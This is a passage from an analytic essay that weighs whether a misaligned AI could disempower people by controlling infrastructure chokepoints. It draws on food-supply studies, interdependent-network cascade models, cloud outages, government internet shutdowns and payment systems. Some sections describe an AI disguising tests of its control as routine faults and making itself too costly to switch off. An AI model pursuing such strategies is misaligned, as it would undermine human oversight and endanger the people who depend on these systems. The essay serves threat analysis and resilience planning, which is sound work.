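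Research on substitutes is more hopeful. ALLFED researchers have studied ways to feed people without the usual supply chains, including eating the grain that now feeds animals, planting more land and converting vehicles to run on gas from burning wood, as was done with about a million vehicles in Europe during the Second World War. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2025) examined how Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, could feed itself without trade or imported fuel. They estimated that food grown in its gardens and parks could feed about a fifth of the population. Another 1,140 hectares on the edge of the city could feed the rest, and 110 hectares of canola could fuel the farm machinery.

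This is an estimate of what the land could produce, and nobody has tested it in practice. New Zealand also has far more farmland per person than Japan or Egypt. Even there, crops take months to grow, so the city would have to live on its stocks until the first harvest. Most substitutes for food take similarly long to arrange, whereas a fuel company can hire more lorries in a day.

### Between the two kinds of evidence

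The observed interruptions were partial, and most ended within weeks. The Hormuz interruption has lasted nine months, but importers could still buy from the rest of the world. In the simulations, the whole world loses electricity and industry for more than a year, and people can do little in response. Real cases of hunger fall between these extremes. Most were wartime blockades, in which an army enforced the shortage.

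An AI that controlled distribution software would at first cause disruption similar to many UNFI attacks at once. To reach the conditions Moersdorf and co-authors assume, it would have to keep power and industry off across several continents for at least a growing season, while engineers tried to restore both. The world's existing grain could feed everyone for about six months if people shared it, and most regions harvest at least once a year. So the AI would have to block both that grain and the next harvest, and blocking the harvest would mean interfering with farms or with their fuel, seed and fertiliser.

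Transport would probably fail first. Cities have days or weeks of food, while the countries that feed them have months of grain, which reaches the cities on lorries and trains that need refined fuel. If deliveries stopped for two months, people would die even in a country with full silos. Lorries and drivers are numerous, but their fuel is harder to replace, so a diesel shortage is more dangerous than a crude oil shortage.

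### Who would go hungry first

Jonas Stehl and colleagues (2025) compared what 186 countries produce with what a healthy diet requires in seven food groups. Only Guyana produced enough of all seven, while Afghanistan, Iraq, Macao, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen didn't produce enough of any. A total loss of trade would therefore hurt both rich and poor importers. Wealth matters a great deal in a partial loss, because a price rise that a Saudi family would hardly notice can leave a Yemeni family without enough to eat. Yemen and Saudi Arabia have similar populations and a similar dependence on imported food, yet in 2018 Yemen spent $1.3 billion on food imports and Saudi Arabia $19.5 billion, according to Jadaliyya's *Calories, Circulation, and Crisis*.

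Within countries, people who buy their food day by day have the smallest reserves, because they lack savings or storage space. Many live in large cities in poor countries. Refugees who rely on aid deliveries are in a similar position, and patients who need refrigerated medicine may have even less time than people who are short of food.

People who grow most of their own food depend less on these supplies. About 500 million farms are smaller than two hectares, and they produce roughly a third of the world's food. Many of these farmers also sell crops and buy fertiliser, so they aren't fully self-sufficient. In much of Africa, however, they use so few industrial inputs that the simulations show only modest losses. Their lives are often hard already. FAO estimated that about 673 million people were hungry in 2024, many of them in farming households, and a bad rainy season can harm them more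 than a supply cut-off could.

An AI would find it very difficult to incapacitate these farmers by cutting off their supplies, because they receive so little through any system it could control. But they have almost no say over the world's computing power or armed forces, so they could keep feeding themselves through a long collapse elsewhere and still be disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

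## Network models and real cases of cascading failure

An AI that controlled only the telephone networks would also disrupt systems it didn't control, because power companies, banks and hauliers all use phones. If knock-on failures like these are usually large, an AI needs very few chokepoints, but if they are usually small, it has to control many more systems and keep each of them shut.

### Four kinds of dependence

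Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguish four ways in which one infrastructure can depend on another. A physical dependence involves goods, as when a power station needs coal delivered by train and the railway needs electricity. A digital dependence, which they call "cyber", involves information, such as the readings and commands used to run a grid from a control room. A geographic dependence comes from being in the same place. Their example is a power line and a fibre-optic cable under one bridge, where neither needs the other but a fire could cut both. A logical dependence is any other kind, and usually involves human decisions. When petrol is cheap, for example, more people drive on holiday and the roads fill up.

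Petit and Lewis (2016) write in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that analysts tend to neglect logical dependence. Yet it caused much of the fuel shortages of 2000 and 2021, when drivers emptied the pumps because they expected them to run dry.

An AI that controlled software would mostly exploit dependence on digital systems. Cutting a digital link usually leaves pumps, lorries and power lines intact, so people can often run them by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. That works only while enough people know how and the equipment still has manual controls.

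A cascade can also follow a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems at once. Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* lists floods and flaws in widely used software among the causes. So an AI that shut off the phones, the grid and the banks together might disrupt water and food supplies too.

### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model of such cascades comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The model has two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one computer, and that computer needs power from the same station. Within each network, links join the nodes at random.

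A node works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. If some power stations fail, their computers fail too. The losses also cut some surviving stations off from the main cluster, so those stations and their computers stop working. The computer network then breaks up in different places from the power network, because its links join different pairs of nodes. The computers that are cut off fail, and so do their stations. The process repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

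A single random network keeps a large connected core as long as each surviving node has, on average, more than one surviving neighbour. If nodes start with k links on average and a fraction p of the nodes survive, this condition is p × k > 1. With an average of four links per node, p has to be above 1/4, so the network keeps a core until about 75% of its nodes are gone.

Buldyrev and colleagues derive the exact condition for the coupled pair to survive, p > 2.4554/k. With four links per node, p must be above 0.614, so the pair collapses when about 39% of the nodes are gone. The collapse is also much more abrupt than a single network's, whose core shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail. The pair's shared core still contains 1.2564/4, or about 31%, of the nodes just before it disappears.

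Under the paper's formulas, operators would get little warning of a collapse. If 38% of the nodes fail, the cascade stops with about 37% of both networks still working. If 40% fail, the working share falls to 53% in the first round, then 43%, 39% and 36%. The losses shrink at first, as if the system were settling down, but then grow again, and by the fifteenth round no core is left. A single network that lost the same 40% would keep 53% of its nodes working.

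Many real networks have a few hubs with a great many links. Random failures seldom hit a hub, so these networks are hard to break up by accident. In the coupled model, however, a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. Networks with hubs are therefore more fragile in the model than networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links.

If real infrastructure behaved like this, an AI could disable systems it had never touched, and people might not realise how close they were to a collapse. But random removal causes a collapse only once it reaches 39% of a network's nodes, which is far more than "a few". An AI could choose its targets, but the model covers only random failures, so it doesn't show how much that would help. It also leaves out repair and assumes that every node depends completely on a partner.

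### What happens when the assumptions change

Many power stations can run for a while without the internet, and many computers have backup power. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only some nodes depend on the other network. When the share of dependent nodes is low enough, failures still spread back and forth, but the collapse is gradual, so a small extra loss no longer destroys everything. For example, if every node in network A depends on network B, and the two have equal numbers of links per node, the abrupt collapse disappears once fewer than about 21% of B's nodes depend on A.

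Geography can undo this improvement. Most power lines and cables connect nearby places, and *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models this with two square grids whose nodes link only to their neighbours. In that model, any dependence between the grids, however small, makes the collapse abrupt. A single grid breaks up after losing about 41% of its nodes, while a fully coupled pair breaks up after losing about 17%.

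However, real networks often follow the same routes, because phone cables and power lines both run between towns. In the original model, the two networks share almost no links. When networks share many links, a failure splits both in roughly the same places, so less damage passes between them. *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics*, a 2016 review, describes Filippo Radicchi's test of this on real data, including air routes between major US airports. The shared links formed a strong core, and the networks broke down smoothly.

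A more serious objection is that failures in a power grid don't only spread between neighbours. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated these flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. It connected some nodes to a communication network, then made 5% of all the nodes fail at random.

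In this simulation, a control centre uses the communication network to detect overloaded lines and reduces supply or demand in the right places before those lines fail. The grid became more robust as more nodes were connected, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. This held both when batteries kept all the communication equipment running and when the equipment sometimes failed along with the local power. Connections did harm only in a version where losing communications immediately shut down the local generators and customers, which Korkali and colleagues regard as unrealistic because it is far from how engineers design grids.

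The study doesn't show that grids are safe in general. Its realistic grid was considerably more fragile than the same grid in a simple model where failures spread only between neighbours. The benefit of connections also comes from a control system designed to stop the cascade. If a misaligned AI ran that system, it could let the overloads continue, and the grid would do no better than one without controls. The grid might do much worse if the AI gave harmful commands, which the study didn't test.

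Repair also changes the result. In the example with four links per node, losing 38% of nodes and losing 40% lead to completely different outcomes, so by the same formulas, crews who restored two nodes in every hundred during the first few rounds could stop the collapse, provided that stations restarted once reconnected. How much time they have depends on how long each round takes. An overload can spread across a grid in seconds, but a phone mast with a battery may take hours to fail.

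Physicists have reproduced the abrupt collapse in the laboratory with coupled layers of superconducting material, according to *Multilayer network science* (2025). That is good evidence for the mathematics, but little evidence of whether electricity and telephone companies are connected in the same way.

### What the records of real failures contain

van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, looked for cascades in news reports of real incidents. Cascades turned out to be fairly common, but most of them stopped quickly. They also followed a small number of routes, nearly all of which began in energy or telecommunications and ran in one direction. An earlier analysis of the same kind of data, from a worldwide database of more than 2,375 serious incidents, found hardly any cases in Europe of two infrastructures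 dragging each other down.

These findings partly support the chokepoint claim, because if most cascades start in energy and telecommunications, an AI that controlled those two would affect far more than one that controlled, say, water or railways. But the feedback loop that destroys both networks in Buldyrev's model seldom appears in practice. For example, a shop that loses electricity closes, but its closure does not affect the power station.

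Newspapers report large and visible failures, so records drawn from them may miss small cascades and the slower ways one outage delays the repair of another. The data also come from a time when far fewer firms rented computing from a handful of cloud companies.

### When the shared component is software

Since 2024 several common-mode failures have begun in software or services that thousands of organisations share.

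| Outage | Scale | Cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | A faulty update to security software | Correction issued in 78 minutes; about 97% of computers back within six days |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Thousands of companies in many countries | An automated system left a blank address record for a database service | About 15 hours |
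| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A firm that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites | An oversized configuration file crashed its software | About three hours for most traffic, six for everything |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | More than 450 million users | Partly a failure during a server upgrade | About 19 hours |

The CrowdStrike failure took longest to repair because many of the affected computers couldn't start up, so CrowdStrike couldn't send them the corrected file. Technicians had to fix them one by one. If each took 15 minutes, 8.5 million computers would need about 2.1 million hours, or a 40-hour week for some 53,000 people. Firms already had that many people, spread around the world. Meanwhile, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines was among the slowest to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

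Amazon's engineers corrected the address record in under three hours, but services kept failing for about 12 more hours, partly because so many machines tried to reconnect at once. The engineers had to let requests through gradually, much as grid operators reconnect neighbourhoods in small blocks after a blackout.

During the Cloudflare outage, many customers couldn't log in to the company's control panel, which made it harder to move their websites elsewhere. The failure of a shared service can therefore also block the workaround. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, but the cause was a change they had made.

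In all these cases the firm that controlled the component wanted to repair it and knew how it worked. An AI that controlled a cloud service would presumably not repair it, so customers would have to rebuild their systems with another provider. Past outages don't show how long that would take, because waiting for the repair has always been quicker.

The Microsoft failure was part of a cluster of outages. McMillan (2026) reports in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that a nationwide halt to US air travel followed it on Friday 13 November, and that the human-resources company Workday went down the same day. By Monday the bank Chase had problems, and so did the tools United Airlines uses to communicate with its pilots. On Tuesday the National Security Agency's internal network crashed and Apple had an outage.

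Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that many people suspected a common cause, but the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by criminals. The companies described routine faults. Microsoft, for example, blamed its outage partly on a failed server upgrade (Grantham-Philips et al., 2026). Large systems fail often enough that several will sometimes fail in the same week by coincidence.

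There may still be an indirect connection. AI tools are finding software flaws much faster than before, and organisations are hurrying to install patches before hackers can exploit the flaws. Hurried patches can cause outages, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching of this kind. If many firms face that pressure at once, their failures can happen around the same time even though no component connects them.

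The cluster matters for the chokepoint claim mainly because it shows how hard it is to tell an attack in progress from an accident. An AI testing its control of a system could hide its tests among ordinary faults for some time. Governments might also mistake ordinary faults for an AI's attack and shut down systems that were working properly.

### AI as a shared component

Suppose three water companies each use an AI system from a different supplier, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three systems fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the suppliers might all have built their products on the same underlying model without the companies knowing. If the fault is in that model, the probability could be as high as one in a hundred.

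*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how the most capable AI systems affect the security of infrastructure, describes how a problem anywhere in an AI system's long chain of data, model files, software libraries, cloud services and updates can create a common-mode risk for otherwise unrelated organisations. Maps of physical connections, such as pipes and cables, would not reveal this risk. Some staff also use AI tools that their employers haven't approved or recorded, which the review calls "shadow AI", so even a careful company may not know how much it relies on AI.

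In one hypothetical example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant for help with faults and maintenance. The assistant makes an unsafe but plausible recommendation, and the operator, who is tired, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays the discovery of the mistake. An AI that needs a human to accept its bad advice has less control than one that runs the grid, but this weaker control would be easier to acquire because companies willingly buy such assistants.

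In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The consequences of an AI failure depend on where the AI is used. A failure at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but if an AI-based control system fails at a utility, people could lose power or water.

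Pendleton and colleagues stress that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. The Cloudflare outage, for instance, cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude. AI and the grid are starting to look a little like the two coupled networks in Buldyrev's model. But the comparison holds only if grid operators can't work without AI, and so far most of them can. In Parshani and colleagues' terms, few nodes in the power network depend on the AI network, though the whole AI network depends on electricity.

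Nobody has measured how fast that share is rising. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to treat the AI sector as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* points out that the sector currently lacks this status, and so lacks the asset mapping and information sharing that other sectors have. Klaver and Luiijf observe that people often come to rely on new digital services before governments recognise them as critical, and that what looks like a toy can soon become part of an essential process.

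Official status would help governments find out who depends on which model. But ARI also wants more protection for the sector, and measures that keep AI running through any emergency could make it harder to stop if the AI itself caused the emergency. Governments could avoid this by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and how infrastructure would run without the AI.

### How dependence raises the cost of switching off

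An AI might never have to threaten anyone if switching it off would be expensive enough. This is a version of MIRI's argument that people will hand over the grid and then find it politically impossible to take it back, but the expense alone can stop them, even without political deadlock.

Whether officials switch off an AI they suspect is misaligned can depend on the cost of doing without it. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the AI running their country's grid is misaligned and will eventually do $100 billion of damage. The expected loss from leaving it on is 0.05 × $100 billion, or $5 billion. If running the grid without it until a replacement is ready would cost $10 billion in blackouts, they will leave it on. If engineers could run the grid by hand at a cost of $2 billion, the officials will switch it off, even though the evidence against the AI is the same.

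Switching off tends to get harder with time. Engineers who know how to run the system by hand retire, and the company doesn't train successors. Designers remove manual controls that nobody uses, or build equipment that reacts too fast for people to manage. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour in this way, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or change course, and they warn that fixing problems later could become prohibitively expensive. Officials might wait for stronger evidence, which is sensible if evidence accumulates faster than dependence but dangerous if it doesn't.

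A country in this position has not necessarily lost power permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions to AI does not amount to disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, realistic ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Paying $10 billion would be painful, but a government convinced of the danger could do it, as governments have in wars and pandemics. Dependence alone would come close to permanent disempowerment only if the cost rose beyond what any society could survive, or if people could no longer recognise the danger.

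Replacing the AI may also be easier than doing without it. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and a utility that kept its data and procedures separate from any one model might switch models in weeks. That would make AI a much weaker chokepoint than SWIFT, whose users would all have to switch together. Replacement wouldn't help if the rival models shared the same fault or officials had come to distrust all of them.

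Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment," in which an AI has limited permissions, works in isolation from other systems, needs human approval for important actions, and acts only in ways that can be undone. Regular practice at running without the AI would serve the same purpose, because operators would learn what a shutdown disrupts while they could still cope with it. But companies would have to pay people whose skills they rarely use, and a competitor that skipped the practice would have lower costs in every year without an emergency.

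## Government communication shutdowns as natural experiments

Governments regularly cut off communications, often to stop people organising against them. These shutdowns resemble hostile control of a chokepoint more closely than accidental outages do, because the government wants people to stay cut off. If control of communications were enough to leave people unable to act, protest movements should collapse during shutdowns.

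### How governments do it and how often

A government that owns the main internet provider can order a shutdown. Other governments threaten to revoke private companies' licences, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute. Some shutdowns stop phone calls as well as the internet, while others stop only mobile data, slow connections until they are useless, or block particular platforms.

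Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the latest yearly total from the digital rights organisation Access Now. There were 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65. Armed conflict triggered 125, and protests or political instability triggered 64. Governments imposed 11 to stop students cheating in exams.

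Most shutdowns are short. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Brief exam shutdowns raise both shares. The Internet Society counted 59 of them in 2025, far more than Access Now, which treats a whole exam period as one shutdown. But Ethiopia cut off its Tigray region for about 819 days, and India cut off or restricted the internet in Jammu and Kashmir for more than 550. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that open-ended shutdowns are becoming more common each year.

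### Does a shutdown stop people protesting?

The best-known case suggests that cutting communications can spread unrest. Egyptians began mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak on 25 January 2011, and early on 28 January the government cut off the internet and mobile phones across the country. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) describes how protests that had centred on Tahrir Square then broke out across Cairo. By 6pm they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army, which stayed practically neutral. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

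Hassanpour argues that the shutdown helped spread the protests. People had to go outside to find out what was happening, and they heard more from their neighbours and less from everyone else. Suppose a woman will join a protest once 30% of the people she hears from have joined. Online she hears from 20 people, four of whom (20%) are protesting, so she stays at home. When the network goes down she hears from only six people on her street, two of whom (33%) are protesting, so she joins. But someone whose protesting friends all live across the city might now stay at home, so the model doesn't imply that shutdowns always spread unrest.

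The shutdown failed to prevent the protests in Cairo, but it may not have caused them to spread. 28 January was a Friday, and activists had called for a day of anger before the government cut off communications. The Muslim Brotherhood, the largest opposition group, had also said that its members would take part. Large crowds would probably have marched from mosques across the city anyway.

Governments cut networks off when they already expect trouble, which complicates nearly every study of shutdowns. Suppose a district normally has 10 riots a week, and officials shut down the internet because they expect 40 next week. If the shutdown halves the rioting, there will be 20 riots, and a researcher who compares the two weeks will conclude that the shutdown doubled the number of riots. GNET's *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (2022), a study of shutdowns and terrorist violence,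 warns against drawing causal conclusions for this reason. Politics also affects where shutdowns happen. Miner's *Strategic disruptions* (2025) found that the pattern in India is consistent with targeting political opponents, although officials usually cite public safety.

In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns in India were associated with increases in violent protest much more than in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that people who can't coordinate turn to violence because a riot needs less communication than a march. This is plausible, but the riots could also have caused the shutdowns. Peaceful movements can also survive shutdowns. For *Digital Barricades and Blackouts*, Madapathi (2024) interviewed participants in the Indian farmers' protest of 2020 and 2021, which won the repeal of three farm laws despite repeated shutdowns. Many of the farmers were camping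 together on the roads into Delhi, so they hardly needed the internet to find each other.

*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) compares daily counts of protests and riots before, during and after shutdowns in African countries between January 2017 and May 2019. Where people were already protesting steadily, protests usually either continued steadily or spiked after a shutdown. Sudan's government blocked social media for 68 days from December 2018, but protesters stayed off the streets on only 18 of the uprising's 113 days, and three of the uprising's four largest surges came during the block. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. Rydzak and colleagues say they weren't trying to establish a statistical link, and they chose cases in which protests were already under way.

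The most carefully designed study is of Myanmar, where the military regime blocked mobile data nationwide six weeks after its February 2021 coup. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control?* maps mobile coverage in each township and compares townships that lost a lot of access with those that had little to lose. If the shutdown affected protest, protest should have changed more in the well-connected townships. Protests fell by about 25% overall, and by a further 8 to 9% for every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, while violence didn't change.

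This comparison deals with the selection problem better than the others, since the block was national and coverage dated from before the coup. It may still overstate the effect, because well-connected townships are mostly urban and soldiers were killing protesters in the cities during the same weeks. Fertig also found that later shutdowns had no significant effect on protest, probably because by then the regime was arresting people for what they posted and many had stopped discussing politics online. In *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, Ruohonen (2021) found that shutdowns and social media monitoring were associated with fewer protests across many countries, which agrees with the first of these results.

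Even the largest of these effects is small compared with what would be needed to support the chokepoint claim, because a country that still has three-quarters of its usual protests has an opposition that can act.

### Shutdowns and killing in Syria

Shutdowns can also help a government use force. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with the dates of internet blackouts. The government killed significantly more people around blackouts, especially where its forces were fighting armed opponents. Gohdes also estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded and found no sign that the blackouts were hiding massacres. Their more likely purpose was to stop opponents from coordinating during an offensive.

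Killings rose just before the blackouts as well as during them, according to EFF, a digital rights group that interviewed Gohdes. That fits a single military plan that included both the killings and the blackouts. So Syria is good evidence that a shutdown can support an attack by soldiers, but it provides little evidence about what a chokepoint holder without soldiers could do.

### Iran's shutdowns of 2019, 2022 and 2026

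Iran has imposed internet shutdowns of increasing length. In November 2019 a sudden rise in fuel prices set off protests across the country, and on the evening of 16 November the government cut off the internet for a week. Security forces killed more than 300 people according to Amnesty International, or about 1,500 according to Reuters. A CPH Tech Policy Brief on Gohdes's later book concludes that the shutdown helped to cover up the violence and frighten witnesses into silence. The protests ended without reversing the price rise.

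In September 2022, protests broke out in Iran after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her for how she wore her headscarf. The government restricted communication mainly through nightly cuts to mobile internet and blocks on WhatsApp and Instagram. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) describes how these measures pushed people onto Iran's national network, which the state can monitor and censor. The protests still continued for months, and faded after security forces had killed more than 500 people and arrested nearly 20,000, by rights groups' counts.

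Iran's 2026 shutdowns were far more severe. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used internet scans to count Iranian devices visible from outside the country. The count fell by 98% after the government cut the country off on 8 January, during new mass protests. Connections began to return on 25 January, but the government cut them again on 1 March, the day after the war with the United States and Israel began, and kept them off for 86 days. The count fell to about 1% of normal.

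The national network keeps government communications and critical services inside the country running during a shutdown, so the state could keep the shutdown going for months. But the state also used a great deal of force. By 12 February, according to Rosson and Anthonio's yearly count, researchers had confirmed 7,002 killings and were investigating more than 11,730 other cases. The Islamic Republic survived both the protests and the war, but it's hard to say how much the shutdown contributed.

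### Nepal's four-day ban

Nepal's government tried a much weaker measure and fell within a week. On 4 September 2025 it ordered providers to block 26 platforms that hadn't registered with it, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. On 8 September thousands of them marched on parliament, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

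People could still communicate during the ban. The internet and phones worked, TikTok had registered and stayed available, and many people used VPNs, which get around a block by sending traffic through a computer in another country. Protesters later discussed who should lead an interim government on Discord, one of the platforms on the banned list. Nepal shows how a cut-off can provoke people who were already angry, but not whether they could have organised without a network. The killings on 8 September probably did more than the ban to bring the government down.

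### How people organised without a network

| Workaround | Example | How soon it mattered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosques and word of mouth | Cairo, January 2011 | Within hours, because people were already meeting for Friday prayers | People must know the time and place beforehand |
| Landlines | Egypt, 2011 | Three days, when a new service began turning voice messages into public posts | Governments can cut them too |
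| Couriers | Kashmir, August 2019 | A day or more, as journalists sent files out with air passengers | Slow replies |
| Leaflets, text messages and neighbourhood committees | Sudan, June 2019 | 27 days until a mass march | Needs an existing organisation |
| Satellite terminals | Iran, January 2026 | At once, for those who already had one | Few terminals, and the authorities jam signals and search for them |
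| Phone-to-phone messaging apps | Nepal, September 2025 | Hours for tens of thousands to download one | Short range, and people need the app before the internet fails |

In Sudan, paramilitaries massacred demonstrators at a sit-in in Khartoum on 3 June 2019, and the military government that had replaced al-Bashir cut off the internet nationwide. Tens of thousands of people still marched on 30 June, and within a week the generals agreed to share power with civilians. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions, had already been organising protests since the previous year.

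Many newer movements grow quickly online with little organisation in person, so they struggle to go back to offline methods, according to Good Authority's *In dozens of countries governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression*. During Bangladesh's student uprising of July 2024, coordination stalled when the government cut off the internet, but the movement later re-formed, according to *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025). Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled on 5 August, 18 days after the shutdown began. By then the government had restored most connections, so the case doesn't show that the students could have won without them.

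Satellite terminals and phone-to-phone apps are the workarounds that have attracted the most hope. By one often-quoted estimate, Iranians had about 50,000 smuggled Starlink terminals when the January shutdown began, or one for every 1,800 people. That is enough to get videos out of the country but not to organise a city. Governments are also targeting satellite internet, and Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of it in 2025, up from four in 2024. Before Uganda's election in January 2026, the opposition urged supporters to install Bitchat, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. The government cut off the internet, and the president won a seventh term amid reports of fraud.

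People can also treat a shutdown as a warning. In the Myanmar township of Tamu, an aid worker said residents ran to underground shelters whenever the phone signal dropped, because they had learned that an air strike usually followed. An AI that cut communications before doing something worse would give a similar warning.

### What shutdowns cost the governments that impose them

In 2025, 28 internet blackouts cost about $19.7 billion, up 156% from 2024, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). The OECD estimated Egypt's direct losses in 2011 at $90 million, or $18 million for each of the five days the internet was off. NetBlocks, which monitors shutdowns, has estimated that a total shutdown costs Iran about $37 million a day. At that rate, the 86 days from March would have cost about $3.2 billion, or roughly 1% of Iran's annual output.

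These figures are rough. A common formula multiplies the length of the shutdown by the size of the digital economy, then adds an allowance for indirect effects. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) calls it a back-of-the-envelope method and argues that a shutdown affects the whole economy. But some customers may only delay their purchases, and the formula counts those sales as lost. The estimates cover losses across the whole economy, most of which fall on citizens and firms, while the government loses some tax revenue. This may be why so many governments find shutdowns affordable. Vodafone, which has a commercial interest in keeping its networks running, argued in September 2026 that shutdowns often fail to achieve governments' aims.

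Whoever shuts down a network also loses the ability to watch its users, or in Farrell and Newman's terms, gives up the panopticon effect to use the chokepoint effect. According to the policy brief on Gohdes's book, killings in Syria tended to be targeted where the government left the internet on and watched its users, and more of the violence was indiscriminate where it cut or slowed the internet. An AI that controlled a phone network would face the same choice, and might prefer to leave the network on and filter it selectively. If it shut the network down, it could keep a private one for its data centres, as Iran does for its ministries, but the people who maintain those data centres would still need phones and shops.

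### Soldiers, outside help and the limits of the analogy

The armed forces seem to have mattered more than the network in most of these cases. Soldiers stayed neutral in Egypt, removed the president in Sudan and refused to keep shooting protesters in Bangladesh, and those governments fell. Iran's security forces stayed loyal, as did Tanzania's, which shot protesters during a five-day blackout after the October 2025 election. People recorded the killings and passed the evidence abroad in small batches, but Tanzania's president stayed in office. India cut phone service in Kashmir while sending in tens of thousands of extra troops and detaining thousands of people. An AI that controlled a phone network but had no police or soldiers would lack the force that seems to have kept these governments in control.

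The shutdowns also covered limited areas and were usually temporary. Egyptians could learn from foreign television what their own government was hiding, and Sudanese activists had supporters abroad. A worldwide shutdown would leave no unaffected country to provide such help.

The war in Tigray is the closest example of a long shutdown of several chokepoints at once. Ethiopia's government cut off communications there when the war began in November 2020, and for much of the war it also cut off banking and electricity. Tigrayan forces still recaptured their regional capital about eight months later. They agreed to disarm in November 2022, after heavy battlefield defeats and a siege in which a very large number of civilians died. The government needed an army to enforce the siege, and Eritrea sent troops to help.

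In one respect, an AI might be harder to resist than these governments were. A crowd needs little more than a time and a place, and it can win by persuading soldiers and officials to change sides. An AI's copies might not be open to persuasion, so people would have to take back the systems it ran. Engineers would do most of that work, and they need to exchange far more detail than a leaflet can carry. Spain's grid operators, for example, had to join up eight separately powered sections of the grid in a few hours. Coordinating that by courier would be very slow.

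## Case studies of exclusion from payment systems

A government can block the payments of a person or country on another continent without sending soldiers. Exclusion from payment systems is therefore more similar than most internet shutdowns to what an AI could do with software alone.

### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a Turkish coffee roaster owes a Brazilian grower $50,000. The roaster's bank deducts the money from the roaster's account and sends a payment message, usually over SWIFT. SWIFT only carries the message, as Fintech Ruminations' *The backbone of cross border transactions* explains. Banks move the money by changing the balances of accounts they hold with one another, as SIX's *Foreign Payments with ISO 20022* describes. If both banks have accounts with the same New York bank, this "correspondent bank" takes $50,000 from the Turkish bank's account and adds it to the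 Brazilian bank's. The Brazilian bank then credits the grower.

If the two sides of a payment use different New York banks, those banks have to settle with each other. Many do so through CHIPS, a system owned by large banks that handles about $1.8 trillion a day, according to Wilse-Samson's *Payments Infrastructure*. CHIPS offsets payments against each other, so if one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million in return, only $10 million changes hands. Less commonly traded currencies need longer chains of banks, and each bank adds a fee and a delay, according to the Bank of England's *Cross-border payments*.

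When a customer taps a card, the card network passes a request from the shop's bank to the customer's bank and returns the approval. It also works out what the banks owe each other, which they settle later.

Whoever controls payment systems can refuse to carry a bank's messages, close the accounts it settles through, or stop approving its cards. Banks that lose SWIFT can send instructions another way, though more slowly and with more mistakes. Losing correspondent accounts is harder to work around, because a message is useless if no bank will hold the money. The United States relies mainly on cutting off these accounts, since most dollar payments pass through banks that must obey US law. It also uses secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign banks with penalties for dealing with people it has sanctioned. An AI without legal authority would need to control the account records at many separate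 banks to cut off access in the same way.

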